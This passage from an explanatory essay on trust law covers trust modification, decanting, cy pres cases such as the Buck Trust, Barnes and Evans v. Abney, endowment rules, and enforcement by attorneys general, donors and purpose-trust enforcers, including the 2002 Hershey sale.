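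The court can also change administrative terms that have become wasteful or impracticable. Cooper warns in *Empty Promises* that some people read the Code as letting judges override a settlor's investment instructions whenever they seem imprudent or inefficient, whatever the settlor wanted. On that reading, an order from Ruth never to sell a favorite company's shares would bind the bank only while keeping them made investment sense. Charitable gifts have their own rule for failed purposes, called cy pres.

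**Settlement out of court.** The family and the bank could sign an agreement that "university fees" includes fees for professional training. Section 111 of the Code allows agreements about what a trust's terms mean, and representatives can sign for children and the unborn. The agreement is valid only if it does not violate the trust's material purposes and a court could have approved it. The ACTEC Foundation's *Trust Modification* observes that the Code does little to define a material purpose, so the parties must judge for themselves what counts as one. They can ask a court to confirm the agreement, which would cost more but make it harder for a later descendant to challenge.

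Most states now let some trustees decant a trust, or move its assets into a new trust with different terms, without a court's approval. The reasoning is that a trustee who could give a beneficiary the money outright should also be able to put it into a new trust for that person. The bank's power to decant therefore depends on how much discretion Ruth gave it.

The Uniform Trust Decanting Act, a model statute from 2015, gives trustees with broad discretion more power to change a trust than trustees with narrow discretion. If Ruth had let the bank pay whatever it thought best for any descendant, it could move the assets into a new trust for vocational training and even leave some descendants out, though it could not add outsiders. Because she allowed payments only for university fees, the bank could update administrative terms but would have to keep the descendants' interests substantially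 the same. It would normally have to give 60 days' notice before decanting, and Ruth could have forbidden decanting altogether.

**Moving the trust.** The bank could transfer the trust's administration to a state with looser rules. Section 108 of the Code requires it to give 60 days' notice to the qualified beneficiaries, broadly those who can receive money now and those next in line. If any of them objects, the bank loses its authority to move the trust under that section.

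Moving the trust would not normally change the law that governs who benefits or what Ruth's words mean. But it can give the bank new powers, because the model decanting statute covers trusts that move into a state that has adopted it. Some states also make it easier to end a trust. In Oregon, according to PocketLaw's *UTC 412*, an independent trustee can end a trust because of unanticipated circumstances if all the qualified beneficiaries consent and no material purpose prevents it. A family that moved its trust there might still have to argue over which state's law applied to ending it.

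### Why specific instructions wear out sooner

Ruth's trust ran into trouble because she tied it to universities. In a 2023 ACTEC Law Journal article, Jeffrey Pennell and Reid Weisbord call this general problem the "dead hand paradox". Settlors who want lasting control tend to write detailed terms, but these are more likely to stop working as circumstances change. David Horton's Jotwell review of the article gives the example of a sick beneficiary who cannot qualify for Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, because the trust must pay that person an income.

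Suppose an instruction depends on one fact that has a 1 percent chance of changing each year. The chance that the fact still holds after 100 years is 37 percent. If the instruction depends on five such facts, and they change independently, the chance that all five still hold is less than 1 percent. Real risks are less uniform and less independent than this, and Pennell and Weisbord describe a tendency in how trusts fare, not a measured failure rate.

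General instructions last longer partly because they control less. "For my descendants' welfare" will make sense as long as Ruth has descendants, but it leaves nearly every decision to the bank. Detailed terms can work well over short periods, as with Adelbert Claflin's payment schedule, which only had to last until he was 30.

Ruth could have kept more control by stating her reasons precisely and leaving the means flexible. She might have written that she wanted her descendants to qualify for skilled work, that university was the best route she knew, and that the bank should fund whatever replaced it. That would have given a court evidence of a material purpose that wasn't tied to one kind of institution. She could also have appointed someone other than the bank to update the terms, and that person might rely on an AI system for advice.

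### Is a perpetual trust perpetual only in name?

A perpetual trust can keep a fund together indefinitely, but it is much less reliable at preserving detailed instructions. Ruth's descendants have a good chance of replacing university fees with another kind of training, but would find it much harder to take the money for any purpose they liked, because most of the ways to change the trust protect her material purpose or her probable intention. Someone also has to seek the change, and the bank has little financial reason to end a trust that pays it fees every year.

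Another review in Jotwell describes a growing willingness to adapt supposedly irrevocable trusts to what current beneficiaries want. Newman (2005), in *The Intention of the Settlor Under the Uniform Trust Code*, considers the Code a reasonable compromise between the beneficiaries and the settlor. But unanimous consent gets harder to obtain as a family grows, and after a few centuries it would be hopeless without representatives or a rule that counts only the people nearest to receiving money. One such rule, published by the Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes, requires consent only from the qualified beneficiaries. Trustees, judges and a small part of the family would therefore make most of the changes to a very old trust.

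Those changes can also prolong a dead settlor's control over the property. A trust made under the old perpetuities rule has an end date, and a review in Jotwell of another article by Weisbord discusses when trustees should ask a court to remove or postpone it. Kansas makes this easier by telling courts not to presume that the old time limit was one of the settlor's material purposes. A trust could therefore continue indefinitely even if the settlor expected the family to receive the property outright after a few generations.

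## When can a court redirect a charitable gift?

Many charitable trusts outlive the need their donors had in mind. A court can then redirect the money to a similar purpose under a doctrine called cy pres, from an Old French phrase meaning "as near as possible". Judges usually allow this when a hospital has closed or a disease has disappeared. They are much more reluctant when the original purpose can still be carried out and the trustee has found a better one.

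The idea of redirecting a charitable gift goes back at least to the Roman Empire. *An Historical and Empirical Analysis of the Cy-près Doctrine* (Ryan, 2023) describes a city that received a legacy for yearly games in the donor's memory, although such games were illegal. The jurist Modestinus thought returning the money to the heirs would be unjust, so he advised the heirs and the city's leading citizens to find a lawful way to commemorate the donor.

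English courts later used cy pres to carry out donors' wishes, but the Crown had a separate power to redirect gifts without regard to those wishes. Early American judges often confused the two and distrusted both, so cy pres became widely accepted in the United States only in the twentieth century.

### How a court decides

Suppose Ruth had left $1 million in trust to run a tuberculosis clinic in her town, and eighty years later the town has no tuberculosis. The trustee would ask a court to change the purpose and would notify the state attorney general. The court would begin by asking whether the purpose had failed. The Maine Legislature's *Cy pres* section, which follows section 413 of the Uniform Trust Code, lists four grounds:

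- **Unlawful:** the law now forbids the purpose, as with a public park for white people only.
- **Impossible:** the object of the gift no longer exists, as with a hospital that has closed.
- **Impracticable:** the trustee could carry out the purpose only with unreasonable difficulty. Tait (2018), in *Keeping Promises and Meeting Needs*, gives the example of land in Hawaii that a donor gave for a nature preserve. Most of it proved unsuitable, and an appeal court held that cy pres could apply.
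- **Wasteful:** the fund is far larger than the purpose needs. The Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of American law, warns that this does not cover a gift that would merely do more good elsewhere.

Under the traditional test, the court also had to find that the donor had a "general charitable intent", meaning a wish to help charity beyond the specific purpose. Otherwise the trust failed and the money went back to the donor's estate. But *Beyond Donor Intent* points out that trust documents rarely address this question directly, so judges often had to guess. In 1963 a Connecticut court refused to redirect a fund for Jewish people in the donor's native Poland because it found no general intent, even though the Holocaust had destroyed the community the fund was for.

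Two courts could also read the same evidence differently. The painter Georgia O'Keeffe gave Fisk University in Nashville 101 works of art on condition that it show them as one collection and never sell them. Fisk ran short of money and in 2005 asked to sell two paintings. A trial judge decided that O'Keeffe had cared only about her specific conditions, but an appeal court found that she had a general wish to promote the study of art in the South. Fisk eventually won approval to sell a half share in the collection to an Arkansas museum for $30 million. In *Time to Sever the Dead Hand*, Leslie (2013) blames the six years of litigation on the vagueness of cy pres.

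Section 413 instead presumes that the donor had a general charitable intent. When the purpose fails, the trust therefore continues and the property does not return to the donor's family. Lopez, in *A Revaluation of Cy Pres Redux*, ranks section 413 as the most important revision of the courts' power since the nineteenth century.

The court must then choose a new purpose. In older decisions, courts looked for the closest possible match, while the Code requires only that the new purpose be consistent with the donor's charitable purposes. Ryan found that courts had moved money from tuberculosis sanatoriums to research on other respiratory diseases. A judge would probably let Ruth's trustee spend the money on treating other lung diseases in the town, but not on building a new town hall.

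Ruth could have tried to prevent this with a gift-over clause, which sends the property to someone else if the purpose fails. The Utah Code's *Cy pres* section gives priority to such a clause even when it benefits a person instead of a charity. Under the model text of section 413, however, a clause benefiting a person prevails only if the property returns to a living settlor or the trust is less than 21 years old. Ruth's descendants therefore could not claim the money after eighty years.

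In Ryan's regression on 1,234 American cases from 1820 to 2019, a clause that returned the property or passed it to someone else cut the odds of cy pres by 83 percent. If courts would otherwise use cy pres in half of cases, such a clause would reduce that share to about 15 percent. From the same 50 percent baseline, an educational purpose raises the share to 64 percent and a medical purpose raises it to 67 percent. The sample contains only cases with published opinions, so it provides little evidence about routine petitions that nobody contests.

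### The Buck Trust

Beryl Buck died in 1975 in Marin County, just north of San Francisco. Her will left most of her estate to help the needy in Marin and for other charitable, religious or educational purposes in the county. The estate included 69,156 rarely traded shares in Belridge Oil.

Dale (1987), in *The Buck Trust*, reports that the tax authorities valued the shares at about $170 each, or $11.7 million in all. In 1979 Shell bought the company for $3,665 a share, which made the holding worth $253 million. By July 1986 the trust had grown to $420 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Settlement Reached in Legal Battle Over $420-Million Charitable Trust*.

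Mrs. Buck had chosen the San Francisco Foundation, which served five Bay Area counties, to distribute the money. The foundation now had about $30 million a year to spend in Marin, the second-wealthiest county in the United States, or roughly $130 for each of its 227,000 residents. The San Francisco Foundation's *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust* says that Marin received three times as much from the foundation as the other four counties combined, despite having only 7 percent of the region's population. The foundation gave one homeowners' association $20,000 to hire a swimming coach.

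The foundation's rules allowed it to change a donor's purpose without going to court, but only by a unanimous vote. In January 1984 its distribution committee voted four to two for a change, with one abstention, so the foundation filed a cy pres petition. It proposed to keep spending only in Marin for three more years and then spend an unspecified part of the income in the other counties.

The foundation argued that Mrs. Buck would not have confined the money to a rich county if she had known how much there would be. John Simon, a Yale law professor who supported the petition, called the windfall a "posthumous surprise". He reasoned that most foundations match the breadth of their work to the size of their funds, and he doubted that she had wanted to be an exception. The foundation also argued that the money would do more good in places with greater needs.

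The petition had several weaknesses:

- **The law.** The foundation did not claim that spending the money in Marin was illegal or impossible, or that the county's needs had all been met. It needed the court to treat inefficiency as a form of impracticability, which went beyond existing decisions. Judge Homer Thompson therefore excluded evidence about needs in other counties.
- **Mrs. Buck's wishes.** She had signed five wills between 1961 and 1973, and all of them limited the money to Marin. Her lawyer and neighbor, John Elliott Cook, said that she and her husband had considered the oil shares their "crown jewel" and thought them worth far more than the market price.
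- **The foundation's record.** It had accepted the trust knowing its new value. In January 1983 its director wrote that worthwhile requests from Marin exceeded the available income, and that he expected this to continue for at least five years.

The foundation's case also required its staff to testify that grants they had made in Marin were inefficient. This infuriated the charities that had received the grants and hurt the staff's morale. In July 1986, after nearly six months of trial, the foundation withdrew its petition and resigned.

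Some of its allies continued the case, so the judge still had to rule. He held in August that spending the money in Marin was not impracticable and that ineffective philanthropy was not a ground for cy pres. He also found that Mrs. Buck had wanted the money to stay in Marin however much it was worth. The trust paid more than $12 million in lawyers' fees.

Nobody appealed, so the case did not settle the law for other California courts. Dale thinks the foundation's best chance was always to persuade a higher court to widen the doctrine, and he finds it mysterious that the foundation gave up before trying.

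The new Marin Community Foundation took over the fund, which is now worth about $800 million. The will required the trustee to spend the money in Marin but did not say that only residents could benefit, so the judge sought major projects in the county that would help people elsewhere. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Charity Groups Vying for Buck's $438-Million Fund*, he considered 21 proposals. He chose three, including a center for research on aging.

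### When a fund outgrows its purpose

Mrs. Buck's will specified where to spend the money but not what to do if there was far too much of it. Many donors leave the same gap, because they choose a purpose with a rough sum in mind. If the fund grows much faster than the cost of the purpose, the trustee can ask to widen the purpose, as the San Francisco Foundation did, or look for more ambitious projects within it, as the judge did.

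Bigger projects stay closer to the donor's words, but they work only if the gift's purpose is broad enough. A county can host a research institute, but a single school may struggle to spend a huge fund sensibly. In 2000 the trust that supports the Milton Hershey School in Pennsylvania had almost $800 million in accumulated income, or about $690,000 for each of the school's 1,163 students.

Reformers had the Buck Trust in mind when they added "wasteful" to the Uniform Trust Code in 2000 as a ground for redirecting a gift. The new ground would help a trustee who could show that a school's fund was far larger than the school could use. It might not have helped the San Francisco Foundation, whose director had said that Marin could use all the money.

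English law would have given the foundation a better chance. Under the Charities Act 2011, a court can change a gift's purpose if it no longer provides a "suitable and effective" way to use the property. The court must consider the spirit of the gift and current social and economic conditions, so evidence about poverty in neighboring counties would at least have been relevant.

Faster economic growth would make this problem more common. Mrs. Buck's shares rose about 22-fold in four years because of an unusual takeover. A fund growing by 30 percent a year would increase by the same factor in about twelve years without a takeover.

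### How the Barnes collection moved

A charity can sometimes avoid cy pres by asking a court for deviation, which courts also allow for family trusts. Courts generally grant deviation more readily than cy pres because it changes only how a trust pursues its purpose.

Albert Barnes, a physician and art collector, displayed his Renoirs, Cézannes and Matisses in a gallery in Merion, just outside Philadelphia, to educate ordinary working people. His rules forbade any sale or loan and required every painting to stay exactly where it was when he and his wife died. By 2002 the Barnes Foundation, which ran the gallery, was short of money and asked a court to let it move the collection to central Philadelphia. Three other foundations promised to help raise $150 million if the court agreed.

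Super Lawyers' *Keeping Matisse in the Hood* describes a preliminary ruling in which Judge Stanley Ott said he might allow the move if it was the least drastic departure from Barnes's wishes. He told the board to first find out how much it could raise by selling art not on display and a property called Ker-Feal. In December 2004 he decided such sales would probably not raise enough and approved the move, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge backs move by Barnes Gallery* (2004).

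Opponents asked him to reconsider, but he found they had no legal right to bring the challenge, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge again rejects foes of Barnes move* (2008). The Los Angeles Times' *Barnes Foundation's disputed relocation is upheld by judge* (2011) reports that he rejected another attempt in 2011, when the new building was already under construction.

Barnes gave much more detailed instructions than Mrs. Buck, yet courts overrode his and enforced hers. Money explains much of the difference. Following Barnes's rules threatened to bankrupt his gallery, while the Buck Trust could afford to follow Mrs. Buck's indefinitely.

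The result also depended on the judge treating the building and the arrangement of the paintings as means of teaching people about art. If the judge had considered them part of Barnes's purpose, the foundation would have needed cy pres. The line between purpose and means is often unclear. A commentary on JD Supra gives the example of a charity that may invest only in insured bank accounts and government securities. If this limit harmed the charity's work, a court could arguably remove it under either doctrine.

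### The park that went back to the heirs

In his 1911 will, Augustus Bacon, a US senator from Georgia, left land to the city of Macon for a park that only white people could use. In 1966 the US Supreme Court held that the park could no longer exclude Black people. Black residents of Macon and Georgia's attorney general then asked the state courts to use cy pres to remove the racial restriction and keep the park open to everyone.

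The Georgia courts refused. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Evans v. Abney*, the trial court considered segregation essential to Bacon's plan, so it held that the trust had failed and the land belonged to his heirs. At the Supreme Court hearing, the residents' lawyer accepted that Bacon had not wanted Black people in his park. But nothing in the will suggested that he would rather have the park destroyed than share it, and the lawyer argued that nobody could know what he would have chosen.

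The Supreme Court upheld the Georgia decision in 1970, five to two. The encyclopedia entry *Evans v. Abney 396 U.S. 435 (1970)* explains that the majority did not consider enforcing Bacon's will to be racial discrimination by the state. Everyone in the city lost the park, including the white residents Bacon had meant to benefit.

Other courts were already saving gifts by removing discriminatory terms. In 1961 New Jersey's highest court removed a religious restriction from a scholarship fund at Amherst College, which had refused to accept the gift with that restriction. Ryan found that Southern courts of the period usually kept racial restrictions on scholarships while courts elsewhere removed them, and that such restrictions had almost disappeared by the late twentieth century. Under section 413, Macon would have started with the presumption that Bacon had a general wish to give the public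 a park.

### Rules for endowments

Many universities, museums and hospitals hold endowments as corporations instead of trusts. The Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act governs these funds in every state except Pennsylvania. It has separate rules for how much an institution may spend and what it may spend the money on.

When deciding how much it can prudently spend, the institution must consider the fund's intended duration and purposes, inflation, expected returns, the wider economy, its investment policy and its other resources. An earlier model law, from 1972, barred institutions from spending investment gains if doing so would take a fund below the gift's original value.

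Suppose a donor gives a college $10 million and a market crash reduces the fund to $9 million. Under the 1972 rule, the college could spend only the interest and dividends until the fund recovered. Under the current rule, it could spend $400,000, even if some of the money came from the original gift, as long as the spending was prudent.

An institution that wants to remove or change a donor's restriction has four options:

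1. **Ask the donor.** A living donor can agree in writing to release the restriction, but the money must still go to one of the institution's charitable purposes.
2. **Ask a court for deviation.** The court can change a restriction on managing or investing the fund if it has become impracticable or wasteful, or if unforeseen circumstances mean that a change would further the fund's purposes.
3. **Ask a court for cy pres.** The grounds are the same four as in section 413.
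4. **Change a small, old fund without a court.** If the fund is worth less than $25,000 and is more than 20 years old, the institution can change a restriction that meets one of those four grounds. It must notify the attorney general and wait 60 days.

The exception for small funds spares colleges from paying lawyers more than a fund is worth, but it covers very little money. A $25,000 fund that spends 4 percent a year provides $1,000 annually. Redirecting larger gifts from dead donors still requires going to court, where most disputes are about what "impracticable" means.

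### What counts as impracticable?

Courts have never settled on a definition. Tait quotes Iowa's highest court, which accepted that the answer depends on the facts of each case. She also quotes a judge in Washington, D.C., who found no local decision defining the word. She compares three institutions that ran into financial trouble.

| Institution | Financial position | Proposed change | Outcome |
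|---|---|---|---|
| Corcoran Gallery, Washington, D.C. | Deficits in most of the previous 13 years; only $4 million of its $73 million in net assets was unrestricted | Move its art and college to two larger institutions | Court approved it in 2014 |
| Girard College, Philadelphia | The board expected its main fund to run out within 25 years | Suspend its boarding program | Appeal court refused in 2016 |
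| Sweet Briar College, Virginia | An $85 million endowment, about a quarter of it unrestricted, and $25 million of debt | Close the college | Settled in 2015 without a cy pres ruling |

The Corcoran judge borrowed a test from contract law and asked whether following the donor's terms would be "unreasonably difficult". The gallery met this test because it was already struggling to pay its staff. In the Girard case, the court relied partly on the college's ability to cover its costs for the coming year. Tait thinks the judges confused impracticable with impossible and should have considered whether the college could survive in the long run.

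Sweet Briar stayed open after alumnae raised money and Virginia's attorney general agreed to lift restrictions on $16 million of the endowment. Tait doubts that a court would have lifted them, because the college looked more like Girard than the Corcoran. Her comparison suggests that institutions must almost collapse before they can rely on cy pres, and by then there may be little left to save. Three cases are too few to establish a general pattern, but Fisk also won only after showing its finances were desperate.

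Tait proposes a lower threshold. An institution could get relief by showing that its finances were unsustainable, or that a restricted gift had gone unused or almost unused for a long time. For example, a scholarship for students from one small region could be opened to a larger region if hardly anyone qualified.

This test would work better for idle money than it would have for the Buck Trust, which was spending all its income. Tait also suggests that a charity could ask for a change if a gift's terms prevented a reasonable public benefit. The San Francisco Foundation could have made that argument, but a judge would still have had to decide how much benefit was enough.

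### Would looser rules discourage donors?

Supporters of looser cy pres argue that the public has a stake in charitable gifts because it is supposed to benefit from them. Donors usually receive tax deductions, and Tait thinks the public's interest should count at least as much as the donor's. *Restricted Charitable Gifts* asks how the public could have a voice when it disagrees with the donor and the charity about what is good for society. If judges answered that question freely, cy pres would begin to resemble the Crown's old power.

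The main objection is that people will give less if they expect courts to change their terms. An opinion article in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Court Ruling Could Influence Restrictions Donors Place on Bequests* (2005), suggested that the Barnes ruling might affect how donors tried to protect their wishes.

Charities seem to share this concern. Dale describes a 1986 newspaper advertisement for community foundations that promised donors their gifts would always serve the original purpose, but did not mention that many such foundations had the power to change that purpose.

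Dale knew of no data showing that donors give less. He suggested looking at Britain, where Parliament greatly widened cy pres in 1960, to see whether donations had fallen. That comparison would be difficult because taxes, incomes and religious habits also affect giving.

Donors who feel strongly about a restriction can partly protect it by spelling it out. If Mrs. Buck's will had said that the Marin limit applied whatever the fund was worth, there would have been much less to argue about. A donor can also name a second charity to receive the money if the first purpose fails. This avoids section 413's time limit on returning money to the family, and gives the second charity a reason to watch how the first one uses the gift.

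Because donors have these options, somewhat looser default rules would probably not discourage many donors from giving. The risk would be greater if courts also overrode clear instructions about what to do when circumstances changed. A sensible reform would relax the test most for old gifts whose donors left no such instructions, since those donors are the least likely to have foreseen present conditions.

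## Who makes trustees obey after the owner has died?

A trustee that wants to depart from the donor's terms can ask a court for cy pres or deviation. It can also quietly stop following the terms, and courts rarely step in unless somebody complains. The terms therefore bind a trustee only while someone notices a breach, has standing (the right to bring that claim before a court), and has enough reason to sue. After several decades there may be nobody who meets all three conditions.

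### Living beneficiaries and the unborn

The beneficiaries of a private trust come closest to making trustees obey. If the bank stops paying Daniel his income, he will notice, he can sue, and he will get the money if he wins. Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, explain why the threat of a lawsuit matters more in a trust than in a company. Unhappy shareholders can sell their shares, and a low share price invites a takeover. A beneficiary like Daniel usually cannot sell his interest and would find it hard to replace the trustee, so a lawsuit is his main protection.

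But Daniel has no reason to enforce terms that work against him. If the bank gave him capital that Ruth meant for the grandchildren, only they would want to object, and they might not know about it. Some states allow "silent" trusts, in which the trustee can keep beneficiaries uninformed. *Fiduciary Governance Without Beneficiaries* (Crawford, 2026) treats these as part of a wider move toward private control of trusts and less court oversight.

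A handful of states also seal trust lawsuits from the public, either automatically or on request. Sealing is rare elsewhere. A 2026 review in Jotwell describes a study of 1,431 trust matters in a San Francisco court. The parties asked for sealing only eight times and usually failed. In a state that seals cases, Ruth's great-grandchildren might never learn that an earlier beneficiary had accused the same bank of the same breach.

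Unborn descendants cannot watch the bank themselves, and the people who represent them in court normally do so only once a case has begun. Between cases, no one has the job of watching it for them.

### State attorneys general

A charitable trust legally exists to benefit the public, so even a student who receives a scholarship from one generally cannot sue to enforce it. Enforcement falls mainly to the state attorney general. Most states require charities to file regular reports with that office, and many give it wide powers to investigate.

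Few offices have the staff to use those powers. *Protecting Donor Intent*, a survey by the Philanthropy Roundtable, which campaigns for donors' rights, cites a 2005 article that found only thirteen states had a department for charities. Klick and Sitkoff think more money would not solve the problem, because most attorneys general are elected and voters seldom reward them for checking a charity's accounts. Publicity prompts investigations more often than annual reports do.

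The law professor Evelyn Brody worries about the opposite problem, an attorney general who intervenes because a case is popular. She cites the cynical view that attorneys general want to become governor. Her main example is the Hershey Trust.

### The Hershey sale of 2002

Milton Hershey, the chocolate manufacturer, founded a Pennsylvania boarding school for needy children and set up a trust to pay for it. In 2002 the trust owned just under a third of the Hershey Company's shares and controlled more than three quarters of the votes. These shares made up more than half of its assets, so a bad decade for the chocolate business could have seriously hurt the school. An investment adviser to the trust testified that the trust's portfolio was twice as risky as a typical college's.

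The trust deed did not require the trustees to keep the company. In December 2001 the office of Mike Fisher, Pennsylvania's attorney general, reportedly urged them to diversify. On July 25, 2002, The Wall Street Journal revealed that they planned to sell the whole company. Workers and residents of the town of Hershey protested, and Fisher, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the sale.

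Fisher's lawyers conceded that the trust was "imprudently" undiversified, but saw no need to fix this within days or weeks. They argued that a buyer might cut jobs and that the public was the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust. The trustees replied that the public benefits when a trust achieves its own purpose, in this case supporting the school. On September 4, a judge sided with Fisher and blocked the sale.

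Two weeks later, the trustees voted ten to seven to reject every bid, including one of $12.5 billion from the chewing gum company Wrigley, which had promised to keep the local factories open. All seven who had wanted to continue with the sale soon left the board, along with three others. Fisher claimed in television advertisements that he had saved more than 6,000 jobs, but he lost the election.

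Klick and Sitkoff used the share price to estimate what this cost. Their method, an event study, separates the effect of a piece of news from ordinary market movements. They first measured how Hershey's shares had moved with the S&P 500 index over the 100 trading days before the announcement. This gave them an expected return for each later day:

*abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)*

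Here *a* is the share's usual return on a day when the market is flat, and *b* is how strongly the share responds to the market. They then divided each abnormal return by the share's usual unexplained daily variation. They also checked the results against 600 randomly chosen days from Hershey's history.

| Day in 2002 | News | Change in share price | Abnormal return, in standard deviations | Chance of so large a move on an ordinary day |
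|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 25 | Plan to sell | $62.50 to $78.30 | +21.3 | Below 0.1% |
| September 4 | Judge blocks sale | $75.60 to $72.51 | −3.9 | 9% |
| September 18 | Trustees give up | $73.81 to $65.00 | −9.8 | 0.2% |

The abnormal return on the first day was 25.5 percent. Three of six competitors also rose unusually that day, but adjusting for them lowered the figure only to 22.6 percent. Klick and Sitkoff conclude that ending the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, including about $850 million for the trust.

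Those dollar figures are too high. Klick and Sitkoff applied the 25.5 percent return to the company's value after the jump, but a return is a percentage of the starting price. Starting from $62.50 a share, the total gain was about $2.2 billion, of which the trust's portion was just under $700 million. That is still around 12 percent of the trust's assets.

The study covers one company, and the price might show only that investors expected a buyer to overpay, not that the trustees had managed the company badly. The trust would have received the money either way, so this hardly matters to it. A better defense of Fisher is that the trust's income had always exceeded the school's costs, so the lost money might not have helped any more children. By 2005 the trust had $8.8 billion and the school had about 1,700 students.

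Share prices do not show Fisher's motives, and his Democratic opponent also opposed the sale. But the court papers show that he put the company's workers and the town first, though the deed named neither. He agreed that the trust should diversify and still blocked the sale for their sake. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* treats the sale itself as debatable but calls his legal argument novel and his conduct outrageous. Pennsylvania's legislature sided with him in November 2002 by requiring charitable trustees to consider the local community in investment decisions.

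### Donors and their heirs

Donors know better than any official what they meant, but traditionally they could not sue once they had made a gift. Lawsuits such as *Musk v. Altman*, over OpenAI, have tested what a donor can enforce. The Uniform Trust Code now lets people who create charitable trusts enforce them while they are alive. Most donors, however, give to charities without creating a trust, and the model law on endowments does not address whether they can sue. A 2002 draft of that law would have let donors of more than $500,000 sue for up to 30 years after their last donation, but the drafters dropped the provision.

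Some states now let donors sue charities that break the terms of an endowment gift. The Montana Legislature's *Safeguarding Endowment Gifts Act* (2025) covers written endowment agreements going back to 1975. If a charity breaks a restriction, the donor has three years from discovering the breach to sue, and must give 90 days' notice first. After the donor dies, an executor, a person named in the agreement or, in some circumstances, a surviving spouse can sue. Faegre Drinker's *Montana Allows Donor Standing for Endowment Violations* counted Montana as the fifth state with such a law. Diallo's *Protecting Donor Privacy and Donor Intent Across the Country* reports that similar bills in Oklahoma and South Carolina stalled in 2026.

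McLaughlin (2025), in *Donor Standing to Enforce Charitable Gifts in the 21st Century*, reports that states that let donors sue have not seen the wave of lawsuits from disgruntled families that charities might fear. These suits can also succeed where an attorney general has given up. In 2001 a New York court let a donor's widow sue a hospital over his gift, although the attorney general had already settled with it.

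Heirs losing interest is the harder problem. Montana's courts cannot award damages to the person who sues or order the charity to return the gift. This stops heirs from suing for a windfall, but they must still pay lawyers to protect a purpose they may not share. If the gift instead returned to the family when its purpose failed, heirs would have a strong reason to watch the charity, but they would gain most if the purpose failed, as Senator Bacon's heirs did in Macon.

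### Co-trustees and trust protectors

Ruth could instead appoint someone to monitor the bank. A co-trustee sees the accounts and, under the Uniform Trust Code, must take reasonable care to stop a fellow trustee from committing a serious breach. But co-trustees make decisions together and may share liability for them, so a co-trustee who reports a breach may be admitting their own part in it.

A trust protector is someone other than the trustee to whom the settlor gives certain powers, such as replacing the trustee or vetoing its decisions. A protector can often act without going to court, which avoids the problem of standing. However, someone must watch the protector, who will also grow old and need a successor. A successor chosen by the family may care more about the family's wishes than about Ruth's, and one chosen by the bank may be reluctant to confront it.

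### Purpose trusts and their enforcers

Purpose trusts depend entirely on such an appointed watcher, because they have no beneficiaries. English judges traditionally rejected these trusts, reasoning that a court can order a trustee to perform only in someone's favor. This reasoning helped defeat George Bernard Shaw's bequest for developing a new 40-letter alphabet in 1957. Judges made a few exceptions, including trusts for tombs and particular animals.

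American courts were less willing to uphold gifts for animals. *Pet Animals* explains that gifts for a pet's care usually failed, either because nobody could enforce them or because the rule against perpetuities measured time by human lives. Some survived as "honorary" trusts, which a trustee could carry out but nobody could enforce. The tobacco heiress Doris Duke, who died in 1993, left $100,000 for her pets in one of these trusts. The ABA Journal notes that this kind of trust left the animals' fate entirely to the trustee.

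Section 409 of the Uniform Trust Code, reproduced in the Minnesota Legislature's *Noncharitable Trust Without Ascertainable Beneficiary*, allows a trust for any valid non-charitable purpose and lets the settlor or a court appoint someone to enforce it. It limits these trusts to 21 years, which is too short for someone who wants a trust to own a business permanently. The Oregon State Bar (2025) describes the section's restrictions as a problem for such owners, and Oregon passed a separate law for them in 2019. The Arizona Legislature's *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary* allows 90 years, and Maine's version of the rule omits the limit.

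Delaware allows trusts for almost any purpose that is not impossible to achieve. Under the Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2019), the Court of Chancery, which handles the state's trust disputes, appoints someone to enforce the trust if nobody named in it will serve. The current text, as published by Counsel Stack, adds that people who receive money from the trust do not become beneficiaries for that reason alone. This gives the trustee more freedom, but the people most likely to notice a missed payment may have no right to sue over it. Anthropic, the AI company, chose a Delaware purpose trust to help select its board.

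An enforcer can ask a court to make the trustee follow the stated purpose, restore misspent money or step down. Jersey requires an enforcer for every non-charitable purpose trust. According to Voisin Law's *Jersey Non-Charitable Purpose Trusts*, the enforcer does not profit from the trust. That removes one conflict of interest, but it may also leave the enforcer with little reason to start an expensive court case.

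Some trustees of pet trusts spend as little as possible on the animal and keep the rest, an estate planner told The Hustle for *The wild world of trust funds for pets*. In *Trusts for pets*, Rounds suggests making the caregiver a beneficiary who receives a yearly payment while the pet lives and loses it for poor care. The caregiver could then sue a trustee who withheld the money, and would have a reason to keep the animal healthy.

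### Was the beneficiary rule only about enforcement?

Crawford (2026) argues in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem* that courts required trusts to have beneficiaries so that someone with a legal claim could monitor the trustee, not because of a unified idea of what property is for. On this view, purpose trusts respond to real limits in that rule, because an appointed enforcer can monitor the trustee in a beneficiary's place.

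She tests the idea on cases where the supposed beneficiary cannot complain:

- **Pets.** A dog cannot read accounts, but a vet or neighbor can see whether someone is feeding it.
- **Cryopreserved remains.** Some people who arrange to have their bodies frozen also leave money for their own revival. Bloomberg Government's *Rich People Freeze Themselves, and Fortunes, for Future Revival* describes a lawyer who requires at least $500,000 for such a trust. The person with most reason to complain may be frozen for 200 years, or forever.
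- **AI companions.** Crawford thinks current law would most likely allow a trust to keep a chatbot companion running forever. A trustee could save money by replacing it with a cheaper model that behaved similarly, and an enforcer who had never known the original might not notice.

Crawford thinks an enforcer leaves some problems unsolved. She argues that the law has shifted from protecting beneficiaries to carrying out settlors' wishes, which removes beneficiaries with rights and gives trustees more discretion. She would rename purpose trusts, impose stricter duties and more oversight on their trustees, and limit how long the trusts last and how much money they can tie up.

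Those last two limits show the main weakness in her account. If the beneficiary rule was only about enforcement, a well-paid enforcer should satisfy it, and a billion dollars could maintain a chatbot forever. A cap on money or time needs a different reason, such as the view that the dead should not keep resources from the living. The beneficiary rule arguably served that aim too. It ensured that a private trust's property was held for someone's benefit, and in England adult beneficiaries could agree to end the trust and take the property.

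Section 409 also fits this broader reading. Besides providing an enforcer, it sets a time limit and lets a court release money the purpose doesn't need. Crawford can answer that her limits rest on her separate arguments about inequality. Her theory explains well why modern statutes require an enforcer, but it doesn't show that an enforcer replaces everything a beneficiary did.

### When enforcement lasts

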